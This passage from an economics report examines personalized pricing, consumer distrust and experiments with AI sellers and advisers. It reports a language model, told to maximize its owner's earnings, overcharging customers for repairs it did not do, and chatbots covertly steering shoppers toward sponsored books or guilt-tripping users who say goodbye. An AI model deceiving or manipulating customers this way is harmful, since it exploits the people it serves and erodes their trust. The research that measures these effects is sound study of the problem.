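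Instacart's order count can also miss customers leaving its app, because it includes orders placed on the more than 380 grocery sites whose online shops the company runs. A shopper who deleted the app in disgust and went to the grocer's own website may still be in the total.

On December 18, in the middle of the uproar, Instacart also agreed to refund $60 million to settle an unrelated FTC case about its delivery claims and subscription sign-ups, so customers who left that month could have been angry about either. Meanwhile, several grocers, including Hy-Vee and Raley's, stopped charging more on Instacart than in their stores, which would tend to attract customers and hide any losses.

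Instacart's chief executive, Chris Rogers, told investors that grocers without markups consistently did better on the platform and kept more of their customers. This may be a sign that trust is good for business, but the lower prices alone could also explain it, and grocers that choose to drop their markups may differ from the rest in other ways.

Instacart stopped the tests and more or less apologized, so its quarterly results since December also don't show what would have happened if it had defended the tests and kept running them.

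In October 2026 DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart, its competitor in grocery delivery, for about $17 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Instacart to be acquired by DoorDash for ~$17B* (2026). If the sale goes through, people who distrust one app will lose the other as an alternative, so steady orders would be weaker evidence of trust than they are now.

Instacart also earns revenue from advertising, which the scandal hardly affected. Rijo (2026), in *Instacart ad revenue gains 23% to $331m in quarter before DoorDash deal*, calculates that advertising and related revenue rose from about $3.23 to $3.62 per order in a year. Much of it comes from brands that pay to put their products in front of shoppers. Paid placement need not hurt anyone, since a shopper may like the advertised cereal. But it is close to what the shop in the thermometer example did, and shoppers can't detect it by comparing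 egg prices.

### Laws

Customers who keep ordering can still complain to their representatives, so the political response may reflect anger that doesn't appear in sales figures. Lawmakers were working on the subject before the Instacart story broke, and New York's law took effect the month before. Bills came faster after the story. The summary below draws on *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Skadden, a firm that advises companies.

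| State | In force from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Sellers must disclose when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data |
| Maryland | October 1, 2026 | Food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to charge people more for food |
| Connecticut | July 1, 2027 | Retailers and delivery services may not personalize prices, and other businesses must tell the buyer at the point of sale if they do |
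| New Jersey | August 1, 2027 | Sellers of groceries may not personalize prices, and shoppers can sue them |

New York's label reads: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, complained that Instacart had buried its pricing disclosures on a page shoppers could reach only by clicking on fine print. The legislature has also passed an outright ban, which was waiting for the governor's signature in August.

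All four laws apply only to prices based on personal data. If Instacart really assigned shoppers at random, none of these bans would have stopped the tests that drew so much public attention to pricing. On the day the investigation came out, Senator Ruben Gallego announced a federal bill, the One Fair Price Act, which also targets prices based on personal data.

Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that the Maryland and New Jersey laws both make exceptions for certain loyalty discounts and promotional offers. Wendy's ended up defending discounts at quiet times, Instacart kept its tests of promotions, and now two states have written a similar preference into law. If this continues, the backlash may do more to change how sellers present price differences than to stop them, with a high list price for everyone and personal discounts for some. Surveys since the 1980s suggest that customers mind this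 less, but it's unclear whether they would be better off.

### The FTC's proposal

On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement explaining how it would apply its existing powers against unfair and deceptive practices to personalized pricing. The statement creates no new ban, and the FTC says it has no authority to forbid personalized pricing in all circumstances.

Under the proposal, a seller should clearly disclose a personalized price whenever customers would otherwise reasonably expect the price not to depend on their data. Lent and colleagues write that a good disclosure would tell the customer that the price is personal, what the seller based it on, and what kinds of data the seller used. For example, a shop could say that it estimated the customer's willingness to pay from past purchases made through the same account. Calling the price "specially selected" could count as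 misleading. So could letting customers believe they are getting a loyalty discount when the shop has raised their price because of their income or shopping habits.

Under the reasonable expectation test, the duty to disclose is strongest where people still trust that everyone pays the same. If shoppers start to assume that every price is personal, a seller could argue that it has nothing left to disclose. Many people in the 2026 focus groups already assumed that companies were charging them personal prices, though the FTC might well reply that a suspicion is different from a reasonable expectation.

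The public had 30 days to comment. Durbin and D'Innocenzio still described the statement as a proposal on October 18, a month after that period was due to end. If the FTC adopts a final text, the Skadden lawyers expect it to matter in state courts too, because many state consumer laws borrow the federal standard and let customers sue.

It is too early to know how these laws affect trust. Maryland's took effect only in October 2026, and shoppers in New Jersey and Connecticut won't see a change until the summer of 2027.

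### Walmart's pledge

Walmart had digital price tags in 2,300 US stores by March 2026. The tags let stores change prices from a central computer, and some consumer advocates fear this could lead to surge pricing or personalized prices. According to Durbin and D'Innocenzio, social media posts also wrongly suggest that the tags scan people's faces or phones.

In September Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, responded to these fears in an open letter, writing, "We price the product, not the person." According to ABC News' *Walmart denies using personal info to set prices* (2026), Walmart promises not to base prices on income, shopping history or willingness to pay, or to charge more because of the time of day, hot weather or a sudden rush for an item. Prices will still rise when Walmart's costs do. The Canadian respondents applied almost exactly this rule to snow shovels 40 years earlier.

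The pledge also covers Sparky, Walmart's AI shopping assistant. Furner said Sparky wouldn't raise a customer's price or hide cheaper products that meet the customer's needs. That goes further than the state laws, which deal with prices but don't stop a shop from hiding cheaper products.

Walmart probably gave up little by making the promise about shelf prices, since its brand rests on "every day low prices" and few grocers seem to change prices during the day anyway. Researchers who followed one grocery chain before and after it installed digital tags found "virtually no surge pricing". The promise can still be useful, because if Walmart broke it, the FTC could treat the public statement as evidence of deception. A retailer that had promised nothing wouldn't face that risk. Shoppers can easily check the promise about shelf prices, because everyone in the aisle sees the same tag. The promise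 about Sparky is much harder to check, since a customer would need to know what the assistant had left out.

### Which practices become cases

Uber, Wendy's and Instacart all met with anger, and two of the three retreated within two weeks of the story breaking. These cases don't show that sellers who use software against their customers usually get caught and back down, because they leave out sellers who were never exposed. Suppose 100 retailers run hidden price tests, and investigators expose three, which all face a backlash and stop. A study of the famous cases would find a backlash every time, though only 3% of the sellers who ran tests faced one. The other 97 would continue without losing any of their customers' trust.

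Some practices are also much easier to expose than others. The Instacart investigation worked because it could compare prices for identical products, such as a dozen eggs. Prices for insurance, loans and car repairs legitimately differ between customers, so finding different prices proves nothing. The public knows about ZipRecruiter's experiment with personalized prices because two economists wrote it up. The well-known cases therefore come mostly from groceries, burgers and rides, where each purchase is small and a bad one gives buyers little reason to leave the market.

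These cases can also make the damage from exploitation look smaller than it would be. Wendy's and Instacart backed down quickly, which limited their losses. Uber kept surge pricing, but it showed riders the multiplier from early on, so they knew what they were agreeing to. None of the three secretly worked against its customers, was found out, and kept doing it. A seller that did would be the best real-world test of whether exploitation drives customers away for good.

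New York requires a label when retailers use personal data to set prices. If a retailer keeps using personal data there, researchers could estimate the label's effect by comparing its sales in New York with its sales in states that require no label, before and after November 2025. They would need the retailer's sales figures by state, and the label would have to be where shoppers can see it.

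## Whether distrust spreads from one seller to a whole market

Most of the evidence on whether distrust spreads from a bad seller to honest ones comes from finance, because economists who study savings, unlike a single shop, can often tell whether people who leave one seller go to another or give up on the market. In the United States, investment advisers report how much money they manage, banks report the deposits at each branch, and some households answer surveys every few years about what they own. The bad sellers in this evidence are mostly fraudsters.

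### Shares, savings and scandals

People who buy shares give money to strangers and rely on what those strangers report. In *Trusting the Stock Market*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) tested whether less trusting people are less likely to buy them. They surveyed members of more than 1,400 Dutch households in 2003, asking among other things whether "most people can be trusted". Overall, 13.5% of the households owned shares directly. Among households with similar wealth, income, age and education, those headed by a trusting person were 6.5 percentage points more likely to do so, a gap about half the overall rate. Differences in optimism and attitudes to risk explained almost none of this gap.

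Trust in a particular seller mattered too. Among 1,834 customers of a large Italian bank, those who trusted their banker a lot were 16 percentage points more likely to hold risky investments than those who trusted theirs little. Both surveys compare different people at one moment, so they don't show what happens when somebody loses trust or how long the loss lasts. Some of the Italians may also have trusted their banker because earlier investments had gone well.

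The collapse of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme in December 2008 provided a better test. Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, had paid earlier investors with money from new ones, and his victims lost between $10 billion and $17 billion, by later estimates. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, took the victims' addresses from court records and studied almost 4,000 investment advisers who had never invested with Madoff. They compared how advisers with clients in states with many victims per head and advisers with clients in states with few fared before and after the collapse.

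Advisers who, as far as anyone knew, had done nothing wrong lost 4.9% of the money they managed for each standard deviation (the typical difference from the average) of exposure among their clients. About 2.7% of all advisers closed in 2009 or 2010, and one standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of closing by 1.2 percentage points.

The estimates imply that clients withdrew a total of about $363 billion from advisers because of Madoff, at least twenty times what the victims lost. That total assumes that each additional victim per head had the same effect everywhere, so it is much less certain than the 4.9%. About $97 billion seems to have gone into bank accounts, since deposits grew about 4% more in postcodes where a victim lived. Nobody knows where the rest went, but some may have stayed in the stock market, in shares that people now chose for themselves.

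Madoff's scheme collapsed during a financial crisis, and his victims were older and richer than most people, but Gurun and colleagues give good evidence that these facts alone don't explain why the victims' neighbors pulled their money out. The result holds when they compare advisers in the same county whose clients live in different states, and when they match advisers whose surroundings are alike in age, wealth and religion. Advisers in the exposed group had not done worse in earlier years, including during the stock market fall of the early 2000s. The money had not come back four years later.

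*Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation* (Giannetti and Wang, 2015) examines more ordinary fraud than Madoff's, covering 704 cases from 1980 to 2009 in which US companies misreported their finances. Using a long-running survey of American households, it compares people in states where many local companies had recently been caught with people in states where few had. When local fraud was one standard deviation higher, households were 1.2 percentage points less likely to own shares. About 31% of households owned shares, so roughly one owner in 25 had dropped out. Ownership had not recovered in later surveys.

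A weak local economy might both expose fraud and make people sell shares. To address this, Giannetti and Wang used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. All of Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems. More frauds therefore came to light in states where Andersen had had more clients, for reasons unrelated to the local economy. Shareholding households in those states were more likely to leave the stock market entirely. A one-standard-deviation increase in fraud raised the proportion who left between surveys by 7 percentage points, from a usual 28%. It had no clear effect on how many new households entered.

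The same two economists also had 1990s brokerage records listing the shares held by more than 30,000 households. After local frauds, people who had owned no shares in the guilty companies sold stock too. They sold shares in honest companies, in companies from unrelated industries, and in companies from states where nobody had uncovered any fraud. A fraud at a local software firm is almost no evidence about a railway a thousand miles away, so it is hard to explain these sales as a careful response to evidence. The simplest explanation is that people had come to trust the stock market less.

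Distrust can spread from guilty firms to innocent ones and last for years. But about 24 in 25 shareholding households kept their shares, even though they did not need to be in the market and had much of their savings at stake.

### Which sellers people lump together

In these studies, distrust spread widely, but not to every institution. Giannetti and Wang report that in states with more corporate fraud, confidence in big business and banks fell in Gallup polls, but confidence in churches and schools did not. Confidence in the media, which help to expose frauds, rose. People seem to withdraw from the institutions they think are like the culprit.

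Clients can misjudge which advisers are risky. An adviser who holds clients' money can steal it much more easily, as Madoff's firm did. Yet Gurun and colleagues found that clients didn't withdraw significantly more from advisers who held their money than from others, perhaps because clients don't know that this matters. Advisers who also offered financial planning, which involves regular conversations about things like retirement, avoided about three-quarters of the withdrawals. Clients relied on whether they knew the adviser, which is understandable but wouldn't have protected Madoff's victims, many of whom knew him socially.

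How people learn of a scandal also affects how far distrust spreads. Madoff found many of his clients in the Jewish community, and withdrawals were concentrated in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population. Bank deposits rose by more than 5% in postcodes with a victim and by almost 3% within ten miles of one, with no measurable rise farther away. People everywhere could read about Madoff in the newspaper, so knowing someone who had lost money seems to have made more difference than news coverage.

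After China's 2008 milk scandal, consumers distrusted products because of their country of origin. Suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk to make it appear to contain enough protein. About 300,000 babies fell ill and six died. Government inspectors tested infant formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22 of them.

Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used customs and inspection records to measure changes in Chinese dairy exports. The guilty companies' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the trend in other industries. The effect on companies whose products were clean was 64% as large. Companies that government inspectors had cleared did no better than companies they had never inspected. Foreign buyers may not have heard the results, or may not have believed them because the same government had failed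 to catch the problem earlier.

Chinese parents still had to feed their babies, so those who could afford foreign formula turned to it. They bought so much in Hong Kong that in 2013 the city limited departing travelers to two cans each. Chinese producers lost a great deal of business, but people kept buying formula.

In each case, people moved toward something they thought was safe from the problem, such as an insured bank account or a foreign brand. If AI sellers cause a scandal, how far distrust spreads will depend largely on which sellers people group together and what they see as the safe alternative. Shoppers might blame one chain, all shopping apps, or every shop with digital price tags, including honest shops that adopted the tags only to avoid printing labels. Most respondents to the Harris Poll and Quad survey said that personalized online prices made them want to shop in physical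 stores, which suggests that at least some people would distrust online sellers as a group.

### One bad purchase on eBay

People hear about fraud on Madoff's scale through the news, but shoppers usually learn about a bad seller by buying from one. The best evidence on what they do next comes from eBay, where millions of sellers share one website.

When eBay began, it wasn't obvious that people would mail money to strangers. Tadelis writes in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that many people did not foresee the rise of marketplaces like this. eBay addressed the problem mainly by letting buyers rate sellers. If ratings worked perfectly, only bad sellers would lose customers.

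Ratings work to some extent. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matching lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names with no history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for the lots sold under his usual name. But in a smaller experiment with newer sellers, one or two negative comments did not change what buyers would pay.

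One weakness of ratings is that buyers are less willing to leave one after a bad experience than after a good one, as *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) points out. The paper adds that it remains unclear how many sales it takes before a seller's ratings show what the seller is like. On eBay, the missing bad ratings meant that more than half of sellers had a perfect score, so a new buyer had little information for telling them apart.

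Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, measured the share of each eBay seller's sales that received positive feedback, so a buyer who left no rating counted against the seller. eBay didn't show this figure to buyers. They then followed buyers over time and found that those who bought from a seller with a low share were less likely to buy again from that seller or from anyone else on eBay, which suggests that they judged the whole site by one seller.

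Sellers with a low share might attract buyers who would have shopped only once anyway. To test this, Nosko and Tadelis ran an experiment in which eBay's search engine ranked sellers with a high share more prominently for a randomly chosen group of shoppers. Those shoppers were more likely to buy again. Because the group was chosen at random, the difference must have come from the sellers they saw.

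A bad seller, like the repair shop that turned exploitative, bears little of this loss, but the marketplace bears more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a marketplace earns $3 on each sale, and a satisfied newcomer buys ten more things from other sellers over the next year. A bad seller makes 100 sales to newcomers, and five of those buyers stop using the site as a result. The marketplace earns $300 from the seller's sales and loses $150 in future fees. If the seller drives away more than ten of the 100 newcomers, the marketplace would be better off without that seller, but it can only know this if it tracks which newcomers come back.

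Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to the situation of AI sellers on a platform, because the purchases are small and ordinary, most of the disappointments involve nothing illegal, and buyers find out one at a time instead of from the news. A shopper who feels that a chatbot talked them into the wrong vacuum cleaner may not remember which of a platform's thousands of sellers ran the chatbot, but they will remember the app. Their distrust would then spread to the platform's other sellers.

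The match supports only a limited conclusion, for two reasons. A buyer who paid $4 more than the next person usually doesn't know it, unlike an eBay buyer whose parcel arrives late or broken. Also, people who leave eBay can shop on Amazon instead. Nosko and Tadelis show that distrust can spread from a seller to a platform, but they couldn't see whether anyone gave up shopping online.

### Markets that people distrust and still use

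Car salespeople always rank near the bottom of Gallup's yearly poll on the honesty of different professions, and usually fewer than one American in ten rates their honesty highly. Americans still buy more than 30 million used cars a year, making this one of the country's largest consumer markets, even though used cars are the standard example of a market that bad sellers could destroy.

People buy used cars from sellers they don't trust partly because they need a car to get to work and can't afford a new one. Distrust also leads buyers to pay a mechanic to look at the car, get a report on its accident history, or buy from a cousin instead. Dealers sell warranties with the better cars, and those warranties would cost a seller of bad cars more to honor. The FTC requires dealers to put a notice on every used car stating whether it comes with a warranty. Buyers who expect trouble also offer less,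 so they and the seller can still agree on a price.

Airlines are a different case, because passengers rarely doubt that they'll get the trip they paid for. They distrust the fare, which they suspect would have been lower yesterday or on another phone. A passenger who thinks the trip is worth $500 can see that the ticket costs $340 and buy it while still feeling cheated. For a long trip, there may be no other practical way to go. US rules also make buying a ticket less risky by requiring airlines to advertise the full fare with taxes included and, for flights at least a week away, to let people hold a fare or cancel free of charge for 24 hours.

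A buyer who distrusts only the price can decide what the product is worth and refuse to pay more, but offering less doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the product itself, as the parents in China did. Most personalized pricing gives people a reason to distrust prices. AI systems that recommend, advise or diagnose also give people a reason to distrust the product, because buyers rely on the seller's software to determine what they need.

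A long record can also make up for a lack of trust. Guiso and colleagues compared stock ownership in 26 countries, using foreign occupation during the Second World War as a sign that a country's earlier market history was a poor guide to its present. In occupied countries, 19% of people owned shares where trust was high and only 9% where it was low. In the other countries, the figure was 19% either way. With so few countries, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people with little trust will still invest if they can see decades of results. AI sellers have no such record yet, and a seller that keeps changing its software and prices may never build one.

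A market can survive distrust but be much smaller as a result. Stock markets in the Netherlands and Italy have operated for centuries, yet most people there own no shares. Wealth can't fully explain this, because Guiso and colleagues found that trust mattered at least as much among the richer half of Dutch households as in the whole sample. This kind of loss is hard to see, because people who never enter a market don't cause a crash, and sellers can't identify the customers they never had. The 30 million used cars may show that distrust doesn't kill a market, but they don't measure how many people take the bus, or keep an old car for another year, because they distrust dealers.

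### How far optimization resembles fraud

Most optimization against users is legal, takes a little from each trade, and goes unnoticed, whereas Madoff broke the law, took everything from some people, and became news around the world within a day. All three differences probably make people less likely to leave than they were after Madoff's fraud, though not equally.

The size of the loss from being cheated matters most, and a calculation based on the model in *Trusting the Stock Market* shows why. Someone with $100 can put it in government bonds and have $105 after a year, or in shares and expect $112. If being cheated means losing everything, a 6.25% chance of it is enough to keep them out of shares, because 93.75% of $112 is $105. (Adding a modest cost of getting started lowers this to about 3%.) If being cheated means losing a tenth of the final value, they would have to think it 62.5%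 likely before bonds looked better. If it means losing only a twentieth, an investor certain of being cheated would still expect $106.40 from shares and would buy some, though fewer than they otherwise would.

Real people may leave sooner than this, since the catalog customers and the participants in Leibbrandt's experiment clearly objected to the unfairness of prices itself. AI that steers someone into a bad loan or a useless insurance policy could also cost that person as much as fraud would.

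Whether people notice the misconduct matters almost as much. When Giannetti and Wang gave more weight to frauds by local companies that had received more press coverage, the estimated effect on shareholding was 3.3 points instead of 1.2. The effects were also larger after Enron, when the press ran about 160 articles on a typical fraud, compared with fewer than 20 in the 1990s. Hidden frauds presumably had no effect on trust. Guiso and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of corporate fraud never comes to light, so these studies measure only the response to discovered fraud. People probably discover a much smaller share of personalized pricing. Instacart's price tests did become public all at once, as a fraud would, but its orders showed no large drop in the following months.

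Legality can limit distrust, because people may forgive a legal practice and a firm can defend it in public. But it can also help distrust spread, because a legal and profitable practice, unlike a crime, is usually not limited to one firm. The neighbors of Madoff's victims were mostly wrong to suspect their own advisers. A shopper who learns that one large retailer adjusts prices to personal data, and that this is legal in most states, would have better grounds for suspecting the others. A legal practice also doesn't lead to a trial or prison sentence, after which people could consider the matter over.

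Late trading, which came to light in 2003, is the fraud that looks most like optimization against users. Some US mutual funds had let favored clients buy at the day's closing price after the market had shut, when the clients already knew news that would move prices the next morning. Their profits reduced other investors' returns by amounts too small for most to notice. Gurun and colleagues cite a study by Choi and Kahan, who found that investors withdrew substantial sums from the funds implicated in the scandal. But investors didn't give up on funds in general, and more money flowed into US stock funds than out of them in both 2003 and 2004. They knew which companies to avoid because prosecutors had published the names, whereas shoppers have no list of the sellers that optimize against them.

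## Experiments with people facing AI sellers and advisers

Shoppers often know when they are dealing with an AI, even if they can't tell whether it is working against them. If they distrust AI sellers in general, they could avoid even the honest ones. Some recent experiments test whether people do this. Others measure what a company gains when its AI pushes customers and what it loses later.

### Experts who can cheat

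In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) recreated the repair market from economic theory with people playing for money. Four experts, in place of the garages, competed for four customers, who each got 1.6 for staying out of the market. About 300 Americans played experts and another 300 played customers, each playing once with no rules, once under verifiability (experts can bill only for the work they did) and once under liability (experts must solve the problem).

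With no rules, 66% of customers went to an expert. Experts planned to overcharge in only 15% to 20% of cases, although about 30% of them planned to cheat at least one of their four customers.

Erlei then replaced the experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, and told it to care only about its owner's earnings. One version got only the rules of the game, and two others also got data from earlier markets, either simulated or human. Customers knew that they faced an AI and that its earnings went to another person. With no rules to protect them, only 44% to 50% of customers went to an AI expert.

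Participants were right to be wary, because the AI did the minor repair every time and billed for the major one. The version without extra data charged 5. Half of its customers ended up with a working repair worth 10, so the average customer received 5 in value and gained nothing after paying. The other two versions charged 7, so their average customer lost 2.

The AI markets produced 37% to 38% of the maximum possible income, compared with 61% for the all-human market. Customers of human experts earned more than twice as much as the experts did. But in the market with the AI version that charged 5, the four experts earned a total of 5.2 and the four customers a total of 3.6, essentially all of which went to customers who stayed out of the market.

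Under verifiability, one AI version attracted as many customers as human experts did. It had seen the human data and posted prices of 4 and 8, which include the same markup of 2 on both repairs. Human experts often post such prices, which theory treats as a sign of honesty. About two-thirds (67%) of the customers who saw these prices entered the market. The AI then did the minor repair for everyone, although the major one would have earned it just as much. Those customers gained 1 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out.

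Liability removed the difference in trust. Between 77% and 78% of customers entered the market whether the expert was a person or an AI, and both kinds of market produced about 84% of the possible income. But customers kept about two-thirds of that income with human experts and only 38% with two of the three AI versions, which charged a price of 8. A rule against bad work can therefore keep customers in a market without protecting them from high prices.

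The AI was dishonest partly because of its instructions, which a business could change. But the same model also tended to cheat in simulations that gave it no objective, so a business can't rely on honesty as the default.

### Showing customers what the AI is for

In the last part of the study, human experts could hand their pricing and repair decisions to the AI. For some, the AI always maximized the expert's own earnings. Others could choose its objective: their own earnings, the total earnings of expert and customer, equal earnings for both, or no objective. A large majority in both groups handed over their decisions. Of those who could choose an objective, slightly more than half picked one that took the customer into account.

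Another 610 people then played the customers, and only some of them could see the AI's objective. The table gives the results with no rules in force.

| AI's objective | Customers who went in | Share of possible income | Average customer earned | Average expert earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chose it, customers saw it | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Expert chose it, customers didn't see it | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
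| Always selfish, customers saw it | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish, customers didn't see it | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose the objective and customers could see it, the market produced 74% of the possible income, compared with 61% in the all-human market. When customers couldn't see the objective, the market produced 52%, and experts gained nothing from being considerate.

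Prices explain much of the difference. The selfish AI charged 3 and 5 for the two repairs, while the considerate ones charged 4 and 8, so the selfish AI looked like the best deal even though it was the worst expert for customers. Among customers who picked an expert without seeing the objectives, 53% chose a selfish AI and 20% chose one that maximized total earnings. When customers could see the objectives, those shares were 11% and 58%.

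The last two rows of the table bear most directly on whether exploitation shrinks trade. Hiding the AI's selfishness raised the share of customers who entered the market from 56% to 70% and the average expert's earnings from 1.1 to 1.9. But it left the average customer with 1.2, less than they would have had by staying out. Sales are therefore a misleading way to compare the two markets, because they were higher in the one that cheated its customers more successfully.

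When every AI was selfish and customers knew it, many switched to a human expert instead of leaving, which raised the share choosing a human from 20% to 53%. In that case, distrust of AI sellers would not hurt human sellers and might help them, as long as customers can tell the two apart.

These gains depend on customers believing the label. In the experiment they had good reason to, because the AI followed the objective it displayed. A real company could advertise an assistant that puts the customer first and run one that doesn't. Erlei expects customers to dismiss such statements unless regulation backs them up. If customers did dismiss them, the gains would disappear.

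### Handing over data that might leak

An AI that serves a customer well can also expose them to higher prices later. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-tailored one worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To get the tailored basket, they had to let the AI use their data, which might then leak to another seller's pricing algorithm. If it leaked, that seller would charge them 130 coins instead of 100 for the next product.

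Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. The tailored basket was never the worse choice on average, because its 15 extra coins offset even a 50% chance of losing 30 coins. A comparison group faced the same chance of the same surcharge, but from a random draw unrelated to their data.

When people knew the risk of a surcharge, about half chose the AI, whether a leak or a random draw would trigger it. When they didn't know the risk, 56% chose the AI if the surcharge was random, but only 42% did if answers about things like their patience and attitude to risk could leak, and 34% if their gender, age and income could.

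Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the risk of a leak assume the worst. Someone who thinks a leak is 50% likely expects no financial gain from the tailored basket, so even a mild dislike of leaks is enough to put them off. Participants also reported that they would feel more betrayed by a leak than by an unlucky draw.

Real shoppers are more like the group that didn't know the risk, because no shop tells them how likely their data is to raise a later price. Even New York's label doesn't show whether the data raised or lowered the price.

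The people who turned down the AI still went on to the next stage, in which everyone could buy a product from the pricing algorithm. Their distrust reduced their use of a helpful tool, but the threat of a leak did not make them reject more of the algorithm's prices. When the researchers offered a label that would rule out a leak in a second round, people who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins for it, although it could earn them at most 15.

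In that second round, people whose data had leaked were far more likely than others to use the AI. The paper mentions resignation as one possible reason. A simpler one is that only people who had chosen the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, and people who liked it once would tend to choose it again. The published comparison doesn't separate these explanations, so it is poor evidence that bad experiences make people more willing to share data. It does suggest that one leak doesn't deter most of these users.

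### A chatbot that sells books

Commercial persuasion is a more ordinary way for an AI to work against its user. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive for free. Some used a search page and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

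| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22% | – |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 27% | – |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61% | 22% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid that it was trying | 41% | 15% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | – |

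The short-run gain from persuasion was 39 percentage points over the search page. Putting sponsored books first had little effect in either format, so the gain came mainly from persuasion. All five models were about equally persuasive.

To measure the later harm from persuasion, the researchers offered each participant $1 to give up the book. Between 30% and 39% kept it, and those the chatbot had persuaded did so about as often as those who had used the search page. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and made the offer again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points among people who had faced persuasion and by 1 point among those who had used the search page.

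That loss is small for a seller. Suppose that 35 of every 100 people keep their book, and that they keep sponsored books at the same rate as others. Out of every 100 shoppers, about 21 would then keep a sponsored book after using the persuasive chatbot, compared with about 8 after using the search page. If the company disclosed everything to every shopper, and all five who changed their minds returned sponsored books, 16 of the chatbot's shoppers would still have one.

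Disclosing the sponsorship could do more damage in a real shop. The sponsored books the chatbot promoted were chosen at random, so they were as good on average as the others. A real seller would more likely promote the books with the highest margins, and a customer who discovered that might be angrier. The experiment also ended after one book, so it measured whether people regretted their choice but not whether they would come back to the shop.

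Labels made little difference here, though they made a large one in Erlei's repair market. One likely reason is that Erlei's customers were comparing four experts and could see from the label which ones would cheat. The book buyers had a single assistant, and a "Sponsored" tag showed them who was paying but not whether the book was any worse. Many didn't connect the tag with the advice. Even with the warning and the tags, participants' accuracy at naming the promoted books averaged only 35%, with anyone who saw no bias scored as zero.

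### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so most earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations. Five of the apps answered 37% of goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. The sixth, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did.

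The researchers then tested the messages on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or stay up to ten minutes more. In a separate study, 1,137 other people read one of the replies, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they were to quit the app.

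| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Remark that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

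All five messages kept people longer. The loss of goodwill varied a great deal and didn't increase with the extra time. The message hinting at something more to say kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were no more likely than the control group to say they would quit or warn others.

The manipulative messages kept people in the conversation longer through curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

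This research measured the short-run gain through people's actual behavior, but the later loss through their stated intentions about an imaginary app. Some of the annoyance was real, though. One participant in the first experiment posted a screenshot of the chatbot's goodbye on Reddit, and others joined in, calling it clingy or possessive.

If a company tested all five messages and tracked both time and complaints, it would keep the hint, which takes the most time from users and which they resent least, and drop the rest. Backlash does restrain sellers, but in this case it would mainly affect which manipulation they use.

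### AI debt collectors

The experiment with the longest follow-up took place at a Chinese company that lends to online shoppers. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's records from 2021 to 2023. The company randomly assigned borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time to get calls either only from people, or from an AI on days two to five after the missed payment and from people after that.

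By day five, the AI had collected about a quarter less of the overdue money than human callers had, a gap of 12 percentage points. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day ten. But a year later, borrowers who had first heard from the AI had still repaid about 1% less.

Borrowers whom the AI had called first also paid later bills less reliably. Among borrowers who dealt only with people, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI group, and it was still 1.3 points higher on the twelfth payment.

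Borrowers may feel less bound by what they say to a machine. On the first call they answered, they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a person. Those who did promise the AI were also less likely to keep their word than those who promised a person.

Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start has a lasting effect. Calls on weekends and calls from new employees also collected less at first, but those gaps disappeared within days. This is only limited evidence that the AI is uniquely damaging, because the weekend gap on the first day was just 1.5 points, against 9 for the AI. The researchers acknowledge that an equally ineffective human caller might have done the same harm.

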